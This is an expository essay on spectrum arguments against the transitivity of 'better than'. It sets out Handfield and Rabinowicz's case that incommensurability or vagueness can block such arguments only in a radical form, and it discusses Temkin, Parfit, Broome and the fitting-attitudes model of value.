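# Handfield and Rabinowicz on Incommensurability and Vagueness in Spectrum Arguments

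## What is a spectrum argument, and why does it threaten the transitivity of "better than"?

In *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments* (2018), Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz examine an argument against the transitivity of "better than", the principle that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. The argument uses a chain of pains, each a little milder but much longer than the one before, and depends on each being worse than the one before. Handfield and Rabinowicz consider two ways to deny this. Some neighbours in the chain may be incommensurable (neither is better, and they are not equally good), or "better than" may be too vague to settle which neighbour is better. They find that both replies work logically, but that against the argument's usual form they work only if the incommensurability or vagueness is radical, meaning that it remains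 however much longer a pain lasts.

Philosophers call arguments of this type spectrum arguments, or continuum arguments. They get from one extreme to another by many small trades of quality for quantity, and the verdict they reach clashes with what almost everyone says on comparing the two extremes directly. The version most of the debate has in mind comes from Larry Temkin's book *Rethinking the Good* (2012). It rests on four views, which Henrik Andersson, in *Spectrum Arguments, Indeterminacy, and Value Superiority*, quotes in full. In short:

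- **View One:** whatever the intensity and length of a pain, a slightly milder pain that goes on for double the time (or triple, or five times the time) is worse.
- **View Two:** a finite series of steps, each to a pain only a little less intense, leads from extreme torture to the mild discomfort of a mosquito bite.
- **View Three:** the discomfort of a mosquito bite is better than two years of excruciating torture, no matter how long the discomfort lasts.
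- **View Four:** "better than", all things considered, is transitive.

The clash arises in a series of very long lives, P1 to Pn, each with fifteen mosquito bites a month. P1 also has two years of excruciating torture. P2 has four years of pain almost as intense, P3 has eight years of pain slightly milder still, and so on. In Pn, the added pain is one extra mosquito bite a month for an enormously long time.

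View One implies that P1 is better than P2, P2 is better than P3, and so on along the series, which by View Two ends at some Pn. Since P1 is better than P2 and P2 is better than P3, P1 is better than P3 by transitivity. Since P3 is better than P4, P1 is also better than P4. Repeating this step shows that P1 is better than Pn, so two years of torture are better than the extra mosquito bite. But View Three implies that Pn is better than P1, and two things cannot each be better than the other. At least one of the four views is therefore false.

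The conflict is puzzling because none of these claims is obviously weak. In *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, Temkin (2014) reports asking thousands of people about short trades of intensity for length, and about torture versus mosquito bites. In the torture case, the victim takes a pill afterwards, remembers nothing and suffers no lasting harm. He estimates that over 95% give the answers that fit Views One and Three. At one lecture to about forty people, only one listener preferred the life with the torture. The polling shows that the puzzle is a real one for ordinary judgement, but it can't show that the judgements are true, since they can't all be true unless transitivity is false.

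The argument needs only that for any length of the more intense pain there is some length, however great, at which the slightly milder pain is worse, as Pummer (2017) formulates the premise in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*. The time need not double at each step. But the word "finite" in View Two is essential, because pains can get milder forever without getting near a mosquito bite, just as the numbers 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on can keep falling without reaching 50. Temkin's 1996 version of the argument assumed that the series would reach the bottom, as Broome (2025) points out in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*. The 2012 wording makes the assumption explicit.

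Temkin credits the first spectrum argument against transitivity to Stuart Rachels, who developed it in 1993 after reading an earlier article of Temkin's. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, gives Rachels's example with numbers: one year of excruciating agony, then two years of something slightly milder, then four, then eight, through twenty-six lettered experiences to 2<sup>25</sup> years (about 33.5 million) of something like a hangnail. One might distrust verdicts about lives that long, because nobody has much practice in judging them. Temkin answers by replacing years with people, so that nobody has to live that long, though the number of people still gets very large. Kraut, in a review of *Rethinking the Good*, retells one such case, in which ten people have a very severe depression, or fifty people have a slightly less severe one, and so on until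 a vast crowd feels "pretty down" once a month.

### The population version

Derek Parfit had explored chains like this in population ethics in 1984, though not to challenge transitivity. His later version, in Parfit (2016), *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, starts from world A, where many people all have a very high quality of life. World B has many more people, all slightly worse off. If any slight loss of quality can be outweighed by a big enough gain in numbers, some such B is better than A, some still larger and slightly worse-off C is better than B, and so on down to world Z, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. By transitivity, Z is better than A, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion.

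The structure is the same as in the pain case, with good things in place of bad ones, but each author doubts a different premise. Parfit keeps transitivity, finds the conclusion unacceptable, and so rejects the claim that a gain in numbers can always make up for a slight loss of quality. He also shows that this claim, applied to the line of descent from early sentient animals to human beings, would imply that some huge number of creatures with pleasures like those of "lizards basking in the sun" would be better than many people living the best human lives.

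### What giving up transitivity would involve

For many years Temkin took his spectrum arguments to show that transitivity fails. In the 2014 article, he withdraws this conclusion as too strong. He now describes them as impossibility arguments, which show that several attractive views are jointly inconsistent but leave open which one to reject. He compares himself to a juggler who cannot keep all the balls in the air and cannot bear to drop any of them. But he still thinks transitivity may be the view to give up, and he has an explanation of how it could fail.

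On what Temkin calls the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on the outcome itself. Each outcome gets something like a score, and A is better than B when A's score is higher. "Better than" is then transitive because "higher than" is transitive for numbers. On the rival Essentially Comparative View, which factors matter, and how much, can depend on what the outcome is compared with. When people compare torture with slightly milder torture, they more or less multiply intensity by duration. When they compare torture with mosquito bites, they instead ask which pain would do serious damage to a life. If each method is right for the pairs it is used on, P1 can be better than P2, P2 better than P3, and so on down the chain, while Pn is better than P1.

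John Broome holds that the transitivity of any comparative is a principle of logic, which would settle whether "better than" is transitive. Temkin grants that people may use "better than" that way, but he is interested in another sense, in which A is better than B if there is most reason, from an impartial perspective, to rank A as more desirable. In his view, whether that relation is transitive depends on what value is like, not on the meaning of a word. This seems a fair reply to an appeal to meaning alone, but Temkin still needs a reason to think that value is essentially comparative.

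Giving up transitivity would have serious practical consequences. Expected utility theory assumes it, and game theory, decision theory and much of economics build on expected utility theory. Everyday choice relies on it too. Someone choosing among seven cars may test-drive two, discard the loser, compare the winner with the third, and continue until one car is left after six comparisons. This procedure makes sense only if no discarded car is better than the final winner, which transitivity guarantees.

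Nebel's argument threatens even the preference for good things over bad ones, which a circle of pains leaves intact because all the pains are bad. It starts with a life, A, that contains three years of ecstasy and one year of agony, with the amounts adjusted so that the life is neither good nor bad overall. B has the same agony, but the ecstasy becomes six years of slightly less intense pleasure. C has twelve years of slightly less intense pleasure again, D has twenty-four, and so on to Z, which has about a hundred million years of very mild pleasure. By the reasoning behind spectrum arguments, each life is better than the one before, yet A is better than Z, since no amount of mild pleasure is as good as years of ecstasy.

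Somewhere along the way, perhaps at D, the life is good overall. Nebel then adds the principle that if x is good and y is better than x, then y is good. So E is good, F is good, and so on to Z. But A is better than Z, and A was neutral by design. Anyone who accepts all the comparisons in the cycle must therefore say that Z, which is good, is worse than A, which is not good. In a mirror-image case, where the amount of ecstasy is fixed and the pain gets longer and weaker, the same reasoning implies that something bad is better than something that is not bad.

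Nebel's argument is hard for opponents to dismiss because it never assumes transitivity. They can reject the linking principle, but it is very hard to believe that Sally is tall and that someone taller than her is not tall by the same standard. Or they can deny that anything is good or bad at all, but that means giving up much more than transitivity.

Pummer reaches a similar result with a different argument. Suppose one pain is worse than two years of torture, and a slightly milder pain can be made worse than the first by lasting longer. It would be odd if the milder pain could not also be made worse than two years of torture by lasting longer. If it can, then because some long period of torture is worse than two years of torture, some longer period of slightly milder pain is too. Repeating this step leads, without assuming transitivity, to the unwelcome conclusion that some very long period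 of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture. Someone firmly committed to essentially comparative value could reject the step, since different factors may matter when the milder pain is compared with the two years of torture. Still, the argument weakens the claim that we can give up transitivity and keep everything else.

### Two ways to break the chain

If "better than" is transitive and torture is worse than any number of mosquito bites, View One must fail somewhere in the series. Suppose that, of any two pains, either one is better or they are equally good. Then at some point in the series, a slightly milder pain is at least as good as its neighbour even if it lasts a million times longer. Pummer calls this a "seemingly implausible fanaticism about slight differences in intensity". Incommensurability and vagueness would each let View One fail less abruptly.

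The standard test for incommensurability, which Ronald de Sousa discussed in 1974 and Joseph Raz took up in the 1980s, is whether slightly improving one of two options makes it better than the other. To use Parfit's example, suppose that being a fairly successful writer is neither better nor worse than being a doctor. If the two lives were equally good, being a slightly more successful writer would be better than being a doctor. But the improved writer's life, though better than the original one, still seems neither better nor worse than the doctor's. If so, the original two lives are not equally good but incommensurable, or in Parfit's phrase "imprecisely equally good".

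Unlike "better than", incommensurability is not transitive. The doctor's life is incommensurable with both the more successful writer's and the less successful writer's, yet the less successful writer's life is worse than the more successful one's. Now suppose that P12 and P13 in the pain series are incommensurable. P1 may be better than P12, but it does not follow that P1 is better than P13, so the argument cannot reach the conclusion that P1 is better than Pn. This does not violate transitivity, which applies only when each item is better than the next. Parfit blocks the population argument in the same way, by claiming that the larger, slightly worse-off world is at most imprecisely equally good.

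The sorites, the ancient puzzle of the heap, illustrates vagueness. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap seems to always leave a heap. But if it does, then removing grains one at a time will eventually leave a single grain that is still a heap. Many philosophers respond by considering precisifications, the admissible ways of making a vague word precise. One precisification might require at least 10,000 grains for a heap, another 10,001. A sentence is determinately true if it is true on all precisifications, determinately false if it is false on all, and otherwise indeterminate. On every precisification, there is some grain whose removal turns a heap into something that isn't one, so it is determinately false that taking away one grain never matters. But which grain this is depends on the precisification, so it is not determinately true of any particular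 grain that its removal makes the difference.

The same can go for "better than". Suppose every precisification puts the lives P1 to Pn in a transitive order, with the torture below the mosquito bites. Then on each precisification, at least one step down the chain is not a change for the worse. It might be P12 to P13 on one and P13 to P14 on another. View One is then determinately false as a general claim, although there may be no step at which it determinately fails. Andersson answers Temkin along these lines, and Nebel tentatively suggests that spectrum arguments are instances of the sorites.

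These are different diagnoses. If P12 and P13 are incommensurable, it is a fact that neither is better and that they are not equally good. If it is indeterminate which is better, there is no fact about how they compare, and each precisification of "better than" may well rank one above the other. On either diagnosis, at least one step in the chain is not determinately a change for the worse.

In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) says he thinks that what looks like incommensurability is really vagueness. He compares an adventurous career with a secure one whose salary can vary. The secure career is better at a very high salary and worse at a very low one. Suppose there is a zone in between where neither career is better and they are not equally good. The edges of this zone are surely blurred, so at some salary near the upper edge it is false that the adventurous career is better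 and indeterminate whether the secure one is. Broome's "collapsing principle" rules this out: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. To support the principle, he imagines having to name a Canberra suburb after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is greater and not false that Exe is, the suburb should plainly be named after Exe, and Broome infers that Exe must be the greater. In the same way, the secure career must be better at the salary near the edge, which means its being better is not indeterminate there. A zone of true incommensurability would therefore need sharp edges, and Broome finds it more plausible that the whole zone is vague.

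This argument depends entirely on the collapsing principle, and the suburb case shows only that Exe has the stronger claim to the prize. Someone who takes vagueness seriously may not accept the further step that it is *true* that Exe is greater. Broome himself is fairly guarded in a later chapter, *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, where he calls two of his arguments for the general thesis inconclusive and adds a third, specific to betterness, based on its connection with what people ought to do. Parfit held that imprecision in value does not come from vagueness in our concepts. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, argues that vagueness does not exclude incommensurability and that value comparisons have room for both. His 2018 paper with Handfield accordingly treats the two as separate options and works out the drawbacks of each.

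## What do Handfield and Rabinowicz prove, and what do they conclude?

Before the joint paper, Handfield (2013) defended the first of the two options, incommensurability, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*. His version of the pain series has twelve items, each lasting longer than the one before. It runs from a month of excruciating torture through food poisoning, bad flu, migraine and a sprained ankle to a mosquito bite that lasts for many years. Each item seems better than the one after it, yet the mosquito bite seems better than the torture.

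Handfield objects that accepting all of these verdicts leaves a person with no sensible way to choose. Suppose she may pick any item on the list and wants one that is not worse than any other. Every item is worse than some other, so her rule gives her no guidance, and she might as well pick the torture. If she compares only two items at a time, she will pay a small sum to swap each item for a better one until she is back where she started with less money, which philosophers call a money pump. Temkin and Rachels reply that a rational person would stop trading. Handfield thinks this reply misses the worse problem, because it doesn't explain why picking the torture at random would be a mistake when all twelve options are free.

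His alternative is an imaginary subject, S, who agrees with most of the trade-offs and would take the mosquito bite over the torture, but balks at two points in the series. One of them is the choice between years of flu and even more years of migraine. S keeps whichever of the two he already has and won't switch even for a small bonus, so he does not regard them as equally good. Handfield suggests that S treats them as incommensurable and follows "status quo maintenance", a rule that the economist Michael Mandler has studied, under which S swaps what he has only for something strictly better. The rule protects S because someone who swaps freely between incommensurable things can end up after two swaps with something worse than an option she passed up.

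S has to balk at least twice. Suppose he balks only at flu and migraine, and write ">" for "is better than". He then accepts this chain:

migraine > sprained ankle > bee sting > mosquito bite > torture > … > bad flu

By transitivity, the migraine is better than the flu, so the two are not incommensurable after all. The same happens wherever the single gap falls. If every other step is a change for the worse, and the last item is better than the first, the item just after the gap must be better than the item just before it. (In Parfit's population version the steps are improvements and the first world is better than the last, so there it is the world before the gap that comes out better.)

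A second gap, for example between mild torture and the next item, food poisoning with a sprained ankle, solves the problem. The chain from the migraine now runs round through the mosquito bite and the worst torture and stops at mild torture. The items from food poisoning with a sprained ankle down to flu form a separate chain, and none of S's judgements forces a ranking between the flu and the migraine. S also has a sensible choice, because nothing on the list is better than the item at the top of either chain.

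Handfield concedes that each step, taken alone, will still look like a clear change for the worse, and that he can't say where the gaps are. He points out that Temkin can't say where transitivity fails either. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain why each step looks clearly worse. Perhaps people mistake incommensurability for betterness. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) later develop a related idea for Parfit's series, in which some worlds are merely "almost better" than the ones before them. This relation is not transitive.

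### Why ordinary gaps are not enough

Handfield's series differs importantly from Temkin's in how long the mosquito bites last. Temkin's View Three puts no limit on their duration. Handfield doubts that people can judge millions of years of mosquito bites, so he claims only that a mosquito bite lasting some definite number of years is better than a month of torture.

Suppose that a slightly milder pain is incommensurable with a more intense one when it lasts between two and ten times as long, and worse when it lasts longer than that. If each pain in a series lasts five times as long as the one before, each is incommensurable with the next, and Temkin's argument fails for that series. But he can build another series in which each pain lasts twenty times as long as the one before. Each pain is then better than the next, so by transitivity the torture is better than a mosquito bite that lasts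 for an extremely long time, which View Three denies.

Incommensurability can therefore block every series that Temkin could build only if it persists under any amount of lengthening. Handfield's weaker claim does not require this. He can accept that the rebuilt series ends in a mosquito bite worse than the torture, because that bite lasts much longer than the one he compared with the torture.

The joint paper is about the stronger claim, which Handfield and Rabinowicz take to be part of the most typical form of the argument. They call one type of harm *radically inferior* to another if some quantity of the first is worse than any quantity of the second. On Temkin's view, torture is radically inferior to mosquito bites, because two years of torture is worse than any quantity of mosquito bites. Torture can meet this definition even if a smaller quantity of it, perhaps a second, is not worse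 than every quantity of mosquito bites.

### The proof

Completeness is the assumption that, of any two quantities of pain, at least one is at least as bad as the other. Under this assumption, the key step is a lemma from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's 2005 paper about goods, *Millian Superiorities*. Restated for harms, the lemma is that if A is radically inferior to C, then for any third type B, either A is radically inferior to B or B is radically inferior to C. The proof takes four steps.

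1. Since A is radically inferior to C, there is a quantity *a* of A that is worse than any quantity of C.
2. Suppose A is not radically inferior to B. Then there is some quantity *b* of B such that *a* is not worse than *b*.
3. By completeness, *b* is at least as bad as *a*.
4. Since *b* is at least as bad as *a*, and *a* is worse than any quantity of C, transitivity implies that *b* is worse than any quantity of C. So B is radically inferior to C.

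If the first pain in a finite series is radically inferior to the last, then by the lemma, either the first is radically inferior to the second or the second is radically inferior to the last. In the first case, there is a break between neighbours. Otherwise, the lemma applies again to the second pain, the third and the last, and so on. If there is no earlier break, there must be one between the last two pains. So with completeness, some pain must be radically inferior to the next one, which is only slightly milder.

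This break can be smaller than it sounds. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three goods whose first units are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each extra unit of a good adds half as much value as the one before. The example also works for harms if the numbers are amounts of badness. The total badness of the third harm approaches 4 but never reaches it (2 + 1 + ½ + …), so one unit of the first harm, at 5, is worse than any number of units of the third. The total for the second harm approaches 6, so enough units of it are worse than one unit of the first. Likewise, enough units of the third are worse than one unit of the second, at 3. But two units of the first harm add up to 7.5, which is more than 6, and two units of the second add up to 4.5, which is more than 4. Both steps therefore contain a radical break, as the lemma requires of at least one of them, although each break takes two units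 of the worse harm rather than one.

The example works because extra units matter less and less. Many people reject this in population ethics, where it makes the value of adding someone depend on how many others already exist. They accept Separability, the principle that people who are the same in both populations make no difference to which is better. Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, shows that under Separability, if a million slightly less good lives are better than one very good life, enough of them are better than any number of very good lives. Suppose one very good life is worse than a million slightly less good ones. If we add a very good life to both sides, Separability implies that two very good lives are worse than one very good life and a million slightly less good ones. If we instead add a million slightly less good lives to both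 sides, it implies that one very good life and a million slightly less good ones are worse than two million slightly less good ones. By transitivity, two very good lives are worse than two million slightly less good ones, three are worse than three million, and so on. So if there is a break at all, it must already be there for a single life, and completeness then makes that life better than any number of lives barely distinguishable from it.

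Without completeness, the proof of the lemma fails at its third step, because *a* and *b* may be incommensurable. This possibility makes Parfit's reply appealing, and the 2018 result addresses it. Thornley notes that Handfield and Rabinowicz also use a weakened form of Separability, but a simple reconstruction of the argument needs only a finite series, transitivity, and the assumption that more of a harm is worse.

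1. Let *K* be a quantity of the first pain that is worse than any quantity of the last.
2. Suppose that, for every quantity of each pain in the series, some quantity of the next pain is worse. Then some quantity of the second pain is worse than *K*, some quantity of the third is worse than that, and so on to the end. By transitivity, some quantity of the last pain is worse than *K*, which contradicts step 1.
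3. So at some point in the series there is a quantity *q* of one pain such that no quantity of the next pain is worse than *q*.
4. No quantity of the next pain is exactly as bad as *q* either, because then a slightly larger quantity would be worse than *q*. Each quantity of the next pain is therefore either less bad than *q* or incommensurable with it.
5. If *q* is worse than a given quantity of the next pain, it is worse than every smaller quantity too. So once the next pain lasts long enough to be incommensurable with *q*, it stays incommensurable however much longer it lasts.

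That leaves two possibilities. Either *q* is worse than every quantity of the next pain, which is again radical inferiority between neighbours, or *q* is incommensurable with all large enough quantities of it. If *q* and every larger quantity of the same pain are incommensurable with all large enough quantities of the next pain, the two types are *radically incommensurable*. If this fails for some larger quantity, that quantity is worse than any amount of the next pain, which is also radical inferiority. So anyone who keeps transitivity and View Three but can't believe in radical inferiority between two nearly identical pains has to accept radical incommensurability between two such pains.

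In fact they have to accept it at two or more steps, for the same reason that S had to balk twice. Suppose lengthening fails at only one step in the series. It works at every earlier step, so some quantity *q* of the pain just before the failed step is at least as bad as *K*. It also works at every later step, so for any quantity *r* of the pain just after the failed step, some quantity of the last pain is at least as bad as *r*. But *K* is worse than any quantity of the last pain, so *q* is worse than *r*, whatever *r* is. The failed step is therefore a case of radical inferiority, not incommensurability.

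### The parallel for indeterminacy

The other option is that "better than" is vague. Suppose that every precisification gives a complete and transitive ranking on which torture is radically inferior to mosquito bites. By the lemma, every precisification then contains a radical break between some pair of neighbours. If the break comes between the same pair on all of them, that pair is determinately a case of radical inferiority. So the appeal to vagueness helps only if the break comes in different places on different precisifications.

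Suppose that on one precisification the break comes between the twelfth and thirteenth pains, and that on another the only break comes between the thirteenth and fourteenth. On the first, a long enough period of the twelfth pain is worse than any period of the thirteenth. On the second, the thirteenth pain is worse once it lasts, say, a thousand times as long. The two precisifications still disagree however much longer the thirteenth pain lasts, so it remains indeterminate which is worse.

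Handfield and Rabinowicz call this *radical indeterminacy*. On their definition, two types of harm admit it if at least one of them has a threshold such that, for any amount of that harm at or above the threshold, every sufficiently large amount of the other leaves it indeterminate whether the first is worse.

With ordinary indeterminacy, by contrast, the milder pain is worse on every precisification if it lasts long enough. If it has to last three times as long to be worse on some precisifications and fifty times as long on others, it is worse on all of them when it lasts a hundred times as long. This vagueness can block a series in which the pains last five or ten times as long at each step, but Temkin can construct a new series with larger increases in duration, just as he can with ordinary incommensurability.

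### What the extreme kind costs

Radical incommensurability is unlike the cases that persuaded philosophers to believe in incommensurability. In Broome's example of the two careers, a high enough salary makes one career better than the other. Thornley gives an example with options that are almost the same, like neighbours in a spectrum. One contract requires 39 hours and 59 minutes of work a week and another requires 40 hours. At equal pay, the second is worse. A raise might make it incommensurable with the first, and a bigger raise would certainly make it better. In the spectrum, increasing the quantity of the milder pain can make it incommensurable with the more intense pain but never make it worse. Thornley concludes that people who rely on this are "positing a new and controversial phenomenon" and can't rest their case on the credibility of the familiar one. In *Can Parfit's Appeal to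 Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*, Rabinowicz later calls such incommensurability "persistent" and grants that it is highly atypical, though he thinks that an account of value in terms of fitting attitudes can explain it.

Handfield and Rabinowicz are more cautious about making the same complaint against radical indeterminacy. They raise the possibility that a big enough difference in duration would swamp any vagueness about where a threshold of intensity lies, but say that there is "less precedent in the literature" for this than in the case of incommensurability, and that they have no robust intuitions about it. Their caution seems right. If one precisification has a radical break at a certain step and another does not, no amount of extra time will make them agree, and the general idea of vagueness doesn't require that it should.

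Their other complaint is harder to avoid. If the ranking is complete, some pain is radically inferior to a pain that feels almost exactly the same, and this is counterintuitive even if it is indeterminate which pain it is. Vagueness means that nobody has to identify the pair, but there is such a pair on every precisification. If the ranking is incomplete and no neighbouring pains are related by radical inferiority, then some neighbours are radically incommensurable, which is also surprising even if it is indeterminate which ones they are.

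Handfield and Rabinowicz say that both replies "formally succeed", but that they have "additional, as yet unacknowledged costs that are significant". They are addressing people who want to save orthodox value theory from the spectrum argument, and are not arguing that transitivity is false. Parfit's reply looked attractive partly because incommensurability is common and most philosophers already believe in it. But the common kind is enough only for someone who, like Handfield in his earlier paper, doubts that torture is worse than *any* amount of mosquito bites.

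## Can the fitting-attitudes account explain incommensurability that no quantity removes?

Anyone who relies on radical incommensurability has to explain why extra time never settles the comparison between neighbouring pains, whereas enough extra salary settles the comparison between two careers. Rabinowicz's explanation starts from the fitting-attitudes account of value, which goes back to Franz Brentano in 1889 and A. C. Ewing in the 1940s. On this account, A is better than B if and only if people ought to prefer A to B. The "ought" concerns whether a preference fits its objects, not whether having it would be useful or morally admirable.

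Rabinowicz built a formal model on this idea in "Value Relations" (2008) and "Value Relations Revisited" (2012). It starts with all the ways of ranking a set of items by preference and leaves out the unfitting ones, such as a ranking that puts a long headache above a shorter one that hurts just as much. The rest are the permissible preference orderings, and they fix how the items compare:

- A is **better** than B if every permissible ordering ranks A above B.
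- A and B are **equally good** if every permissible ordering ranks them level.
- A and B are **on a par** if some permissible ordering ranks A above B and another ranks B above A.

In Parfit's example, one permissible ordering might put both writers' lives above the doctor's, and another might put both below it. Every permissible ordering puts the more successful writer's life above the less successful writer's. So the more successful writer's life is better than the other writer's, but both are on a par with the doctor's.

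Parity is only one form of incommensurability. Rabinowicz counts four attitudes to a pair of items: preferring one, preferring the other, being indifferent, and having no settled preference. Any combination of these might be permissible, which makes fifteen possible value relations. Three of them are better, worse and equally good. The other twelve are forms of incommensurability, and four of those are forms of parity. In the most extreme form of incommensurability, neither preference nor indifference is fitting. Rabinowicz's tentative example is Sophie's Choice, in which a mother must decide which of her children to save.

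If each permissible ordering is transitive, so is "better than". Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Then every permissible ordering ranks A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C, so A is better than C. Parity is not transitive, because orderings that differ on how they rank A and B may all rank A and C the same way.

This derivation won't persuade Temkin, who can reply that if value is essentially comparative, a cycle of preferences may be fitting. Rabinowicz himself sees a weakness in it. The transitivity of "better than" looks like a conceptual truth, but in his model it depends on a requirement that people's preferences could violate. In his 2012 paper he understands preferring as "favouring more", so that transitivity follows from the meaning of "more", as Hájek and Rabinowicz explain in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2021). But this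 again appeals to the meaning of a comparative, and Temkin was not persuaded when Broome made such an appeal.

### Adding vagueness to the model

The model doesn't require a sharp line between permissible and unfitting orderings. In his 2009 paper, Rabinowicz leaves it indeterminate whether some orderings are permissible. In his example, world B is world A plus one person, at a level of well-being where adding them makes the world neither better nor worse. World C has the same extra person at a higher level, near the point where the addition starts to make the world better.

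Rabinowicz considers two precisifications of "permissible". On both, some permissible orderings rank A above B and others rank B above A, so A and B are determinately on a par. On the stricter precisification, every permissible ordering ranks C above A, so C is better than A. The looser one also allows an ordering that ranks A above C, so A and C are on a par. It is therefore indeterminate whether C is better than A or on a par with it. The model thus contains both vagueness and incommensurability.

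Broome's collapsing principle rules out this result, because if it is false that A is better than C, but not false that C is better than A, then C must be better than A. Rabinowicz rejects the principle, using an example from Erik Carlson. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect, except that only Alf has rhetorical skills. If it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, then it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth, but plainly false that Beth is better than Alf. Broome doubts that it can be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to value. The example seems hard to dismiss on that ground, since the boundaries of philosophical excellence are surely vague.

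This kind of vagueness can make it unclear which neighbours in a spectrum are incommensurable, but it doesn't explain why no amount of lengthening removes the incommensurability.

### Thresholds in different places

The account can explain this incommensurability by how the permissible orderings disagree. With the two careers, the orderings disagree about how much money makes up for a duller life, but on each ordering some sum is enough. A salary above all those sums ends the disagreement. Suppose instead that each ordering has a threshold of intensity, and no length of pain below it is as bad as a period of pain above it. If the threshold differs between orderings, extra time cannot make them agree.

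Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| Pain | Intensity | Years | Intensity × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Pain 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Pain 3 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Pain 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

Suppose there are three permissible orderings, with thresholds at intensities 4, 3 and 2. On each, the worse pain is the one with more years at or above the threshold. If two pains tie, the worse one has the higher product of intensity and years. From worst to least bad, the rankings are:

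- **Threshold 4:** Pain 1, Pain 4, Pain 3, Pain 2
- **Threshold 3:** Pain 2, Pain 1, Pain 4, Pain 3
- **Threshold 2:** Pain 3, Pain 2, Pain 1, Pain 4

Two of the three orderings rank Pain 2 as worse than Pain 1, two rank Pain 3 as worse than Pain 2, and two rank Pain 4 as worse than Pain 3. But all three rank Pain 1 as worse than Pain 4, which never reaches any of the thresholds. So Pain 1 is worse than Pain 4, and each pain is on a par with the next.

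Making the milder pain longer changes none of this. If Pain 2 lasted a million years, it would still include no time at intensity 4, so the ordering with that threshold would still rank Pain 1 as worse. The other two orderings already rank Pain 2 as worse, and extra years can't reverse that. The same holds for the other neighbouring pains, so neighbours are radically incommensurable, although no pain is radically inferior to the next.

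The 2018 paper contributes parts of this explanation. Hájek and Rabinowicz cite it for an example of a threshold in levels of pain and for the idea that incommensurability can persist. But Handfield and Rabinowicz count the radical kind as a drawback. Rabinowicz gives the full explanation, that persistent incommensurability is parity and that parity is the permissibility of opposing preferences, in a later chapter, *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*. The chapter first appeared in working papers edited by Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen (2019), then in a 2022 book on Parfit's legacy.

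This partly answers Thornley's charge that radical incommensurability is a new and controversial phenomenon. On the fitting-attitudes account, radical incommensurability is the same relation that holds between the two careers, and it persists whatever the quantity because the orderings differ over a threshold rather than a rate of exchange. But the familiar cases give no reason to think that preferences with such thresholds are fitting, so that claim needs separate support.

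In discussing Parfit's population argument, Hájek and Rabinowicz imagine populations who spend their lives listening to Bach, Strauss, Kenny G or the local army band. Each population is larger than the one before but has worse music. On every permissible ordering, a life of muzak is drab and no number of drab lives makes up for the loss of music, but the orderings differ on where muzak begins. More generally, a threshold may be a point where something valuable disappears. If people gradually become less connected with others, for example, they may reach a point where they can no longer flourish.

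### Why each step looks like a change for the worse

When people compare Einstein's genius with Bach's, they feel torn or disagree with each other. In a spectrum, however, nearly everyone gives the same answer at every step. If some neighbours in the spectrum are incommensurable, the fitting-attitudes account needs to explain why hardly anyone notices.

Hájek and Rabinowicz answer that incommensurability comes in degrees. Einstein and Bach may be incommensurable in genius. Einstein and Chopin may be too, but it is a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, and easier still to favour him over Schumann. Einstein is clearly a greater genius than Salieri. The degree depends on the share of permissible orderings that agree. If nearly all of them, but not all, rank A above B, then A is *almost better* than B. People can easily mistake this for being better, and their mistakes all go in the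 same direction because the majority of orderings always does.

"Almost better" is not transitive. Hájek and Rabinowicz first show this with three orderings of four populations that have the same pattern as the pains above, if two-thirds counts as "almost all". They then give a recipe for longer series. With *n* options there are *n* − 1 steps, and the recipe produces *n* − 1 orderings, each of which goes against the trend at a different step. So the share of orderings that favour each step is

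(*n* − 2) / (*n* − 1)

which is 99% when *n* is 101. Yet every ordering ranks the first option above the last. In the pain version, 99 of the 100 orderings say at each step that the next pain is worse, and all 100 say that the last pain is better than the first.

The result resembles Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majorities prefer 3 to 2, 2 to 1 and 1 to 3 although no voter has cyclical preferences. The recipe yields a stronger result, because the preference that completes the cycle is unanimous.

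This explains the pull of spectrum arguments well, and better than a bare appeal to incommensurability does, but it has a limit. If every ordering ranks the first pain as worse than the last, every ordering must conflict with at least one step. The shares of orderings that conflict with each step must therefore add up to at least 100% across the series. In a series of twelve pains, like Handfield's, some step must conflict with at least one in eleven orderings, and that step ought to feel slightly doubtful. Hájek and Rabinowicz do think that people hesitate a little.

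They also allow some orderings more weight than others, because some ways of balancing quality against quantity may be more reasonable. But they choose the weights to fit people's judgements about value, so the 99% is not independent evidence that those judgements are nearly right.

If "almost better" is too demanding, the paradox returns. Suppose it requires weight 1. With infinitely many orderings, a set of them can have weight 1 and still leave some out, just as a random point on a line has zero probability of landing at any particular place. At each step, the orderings that don't rank the next population above the previous one have weight zero, and over finitely many steps their combined weight is still zero. So some orderings rank every population above the one before it. By transitivity, they rank the last population above the first, so the first is not better than the last.

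### The break inside each ordering

Hájek and Rabinowicz prove that the permissible orderings must have thresholds if they are complete and transitive. If such an ordering ranks the first pain as worse than any length of the last, it must also rank some pain as worse than any length of the next one. The proof closely resembles Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's lemma, applied to one ordering at a time.

So each ordering contains the kind of break that incommensurability was meant to avoid. Incomplete orderings, which leave some pairs unranked, can avoid this break by leaving certain neighbours unranked at every length, but then we need to explain why anyone's preferences would have such gaps. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that a person with gaps may be undecided between complete orderings, but each of those would still contain a threshold.

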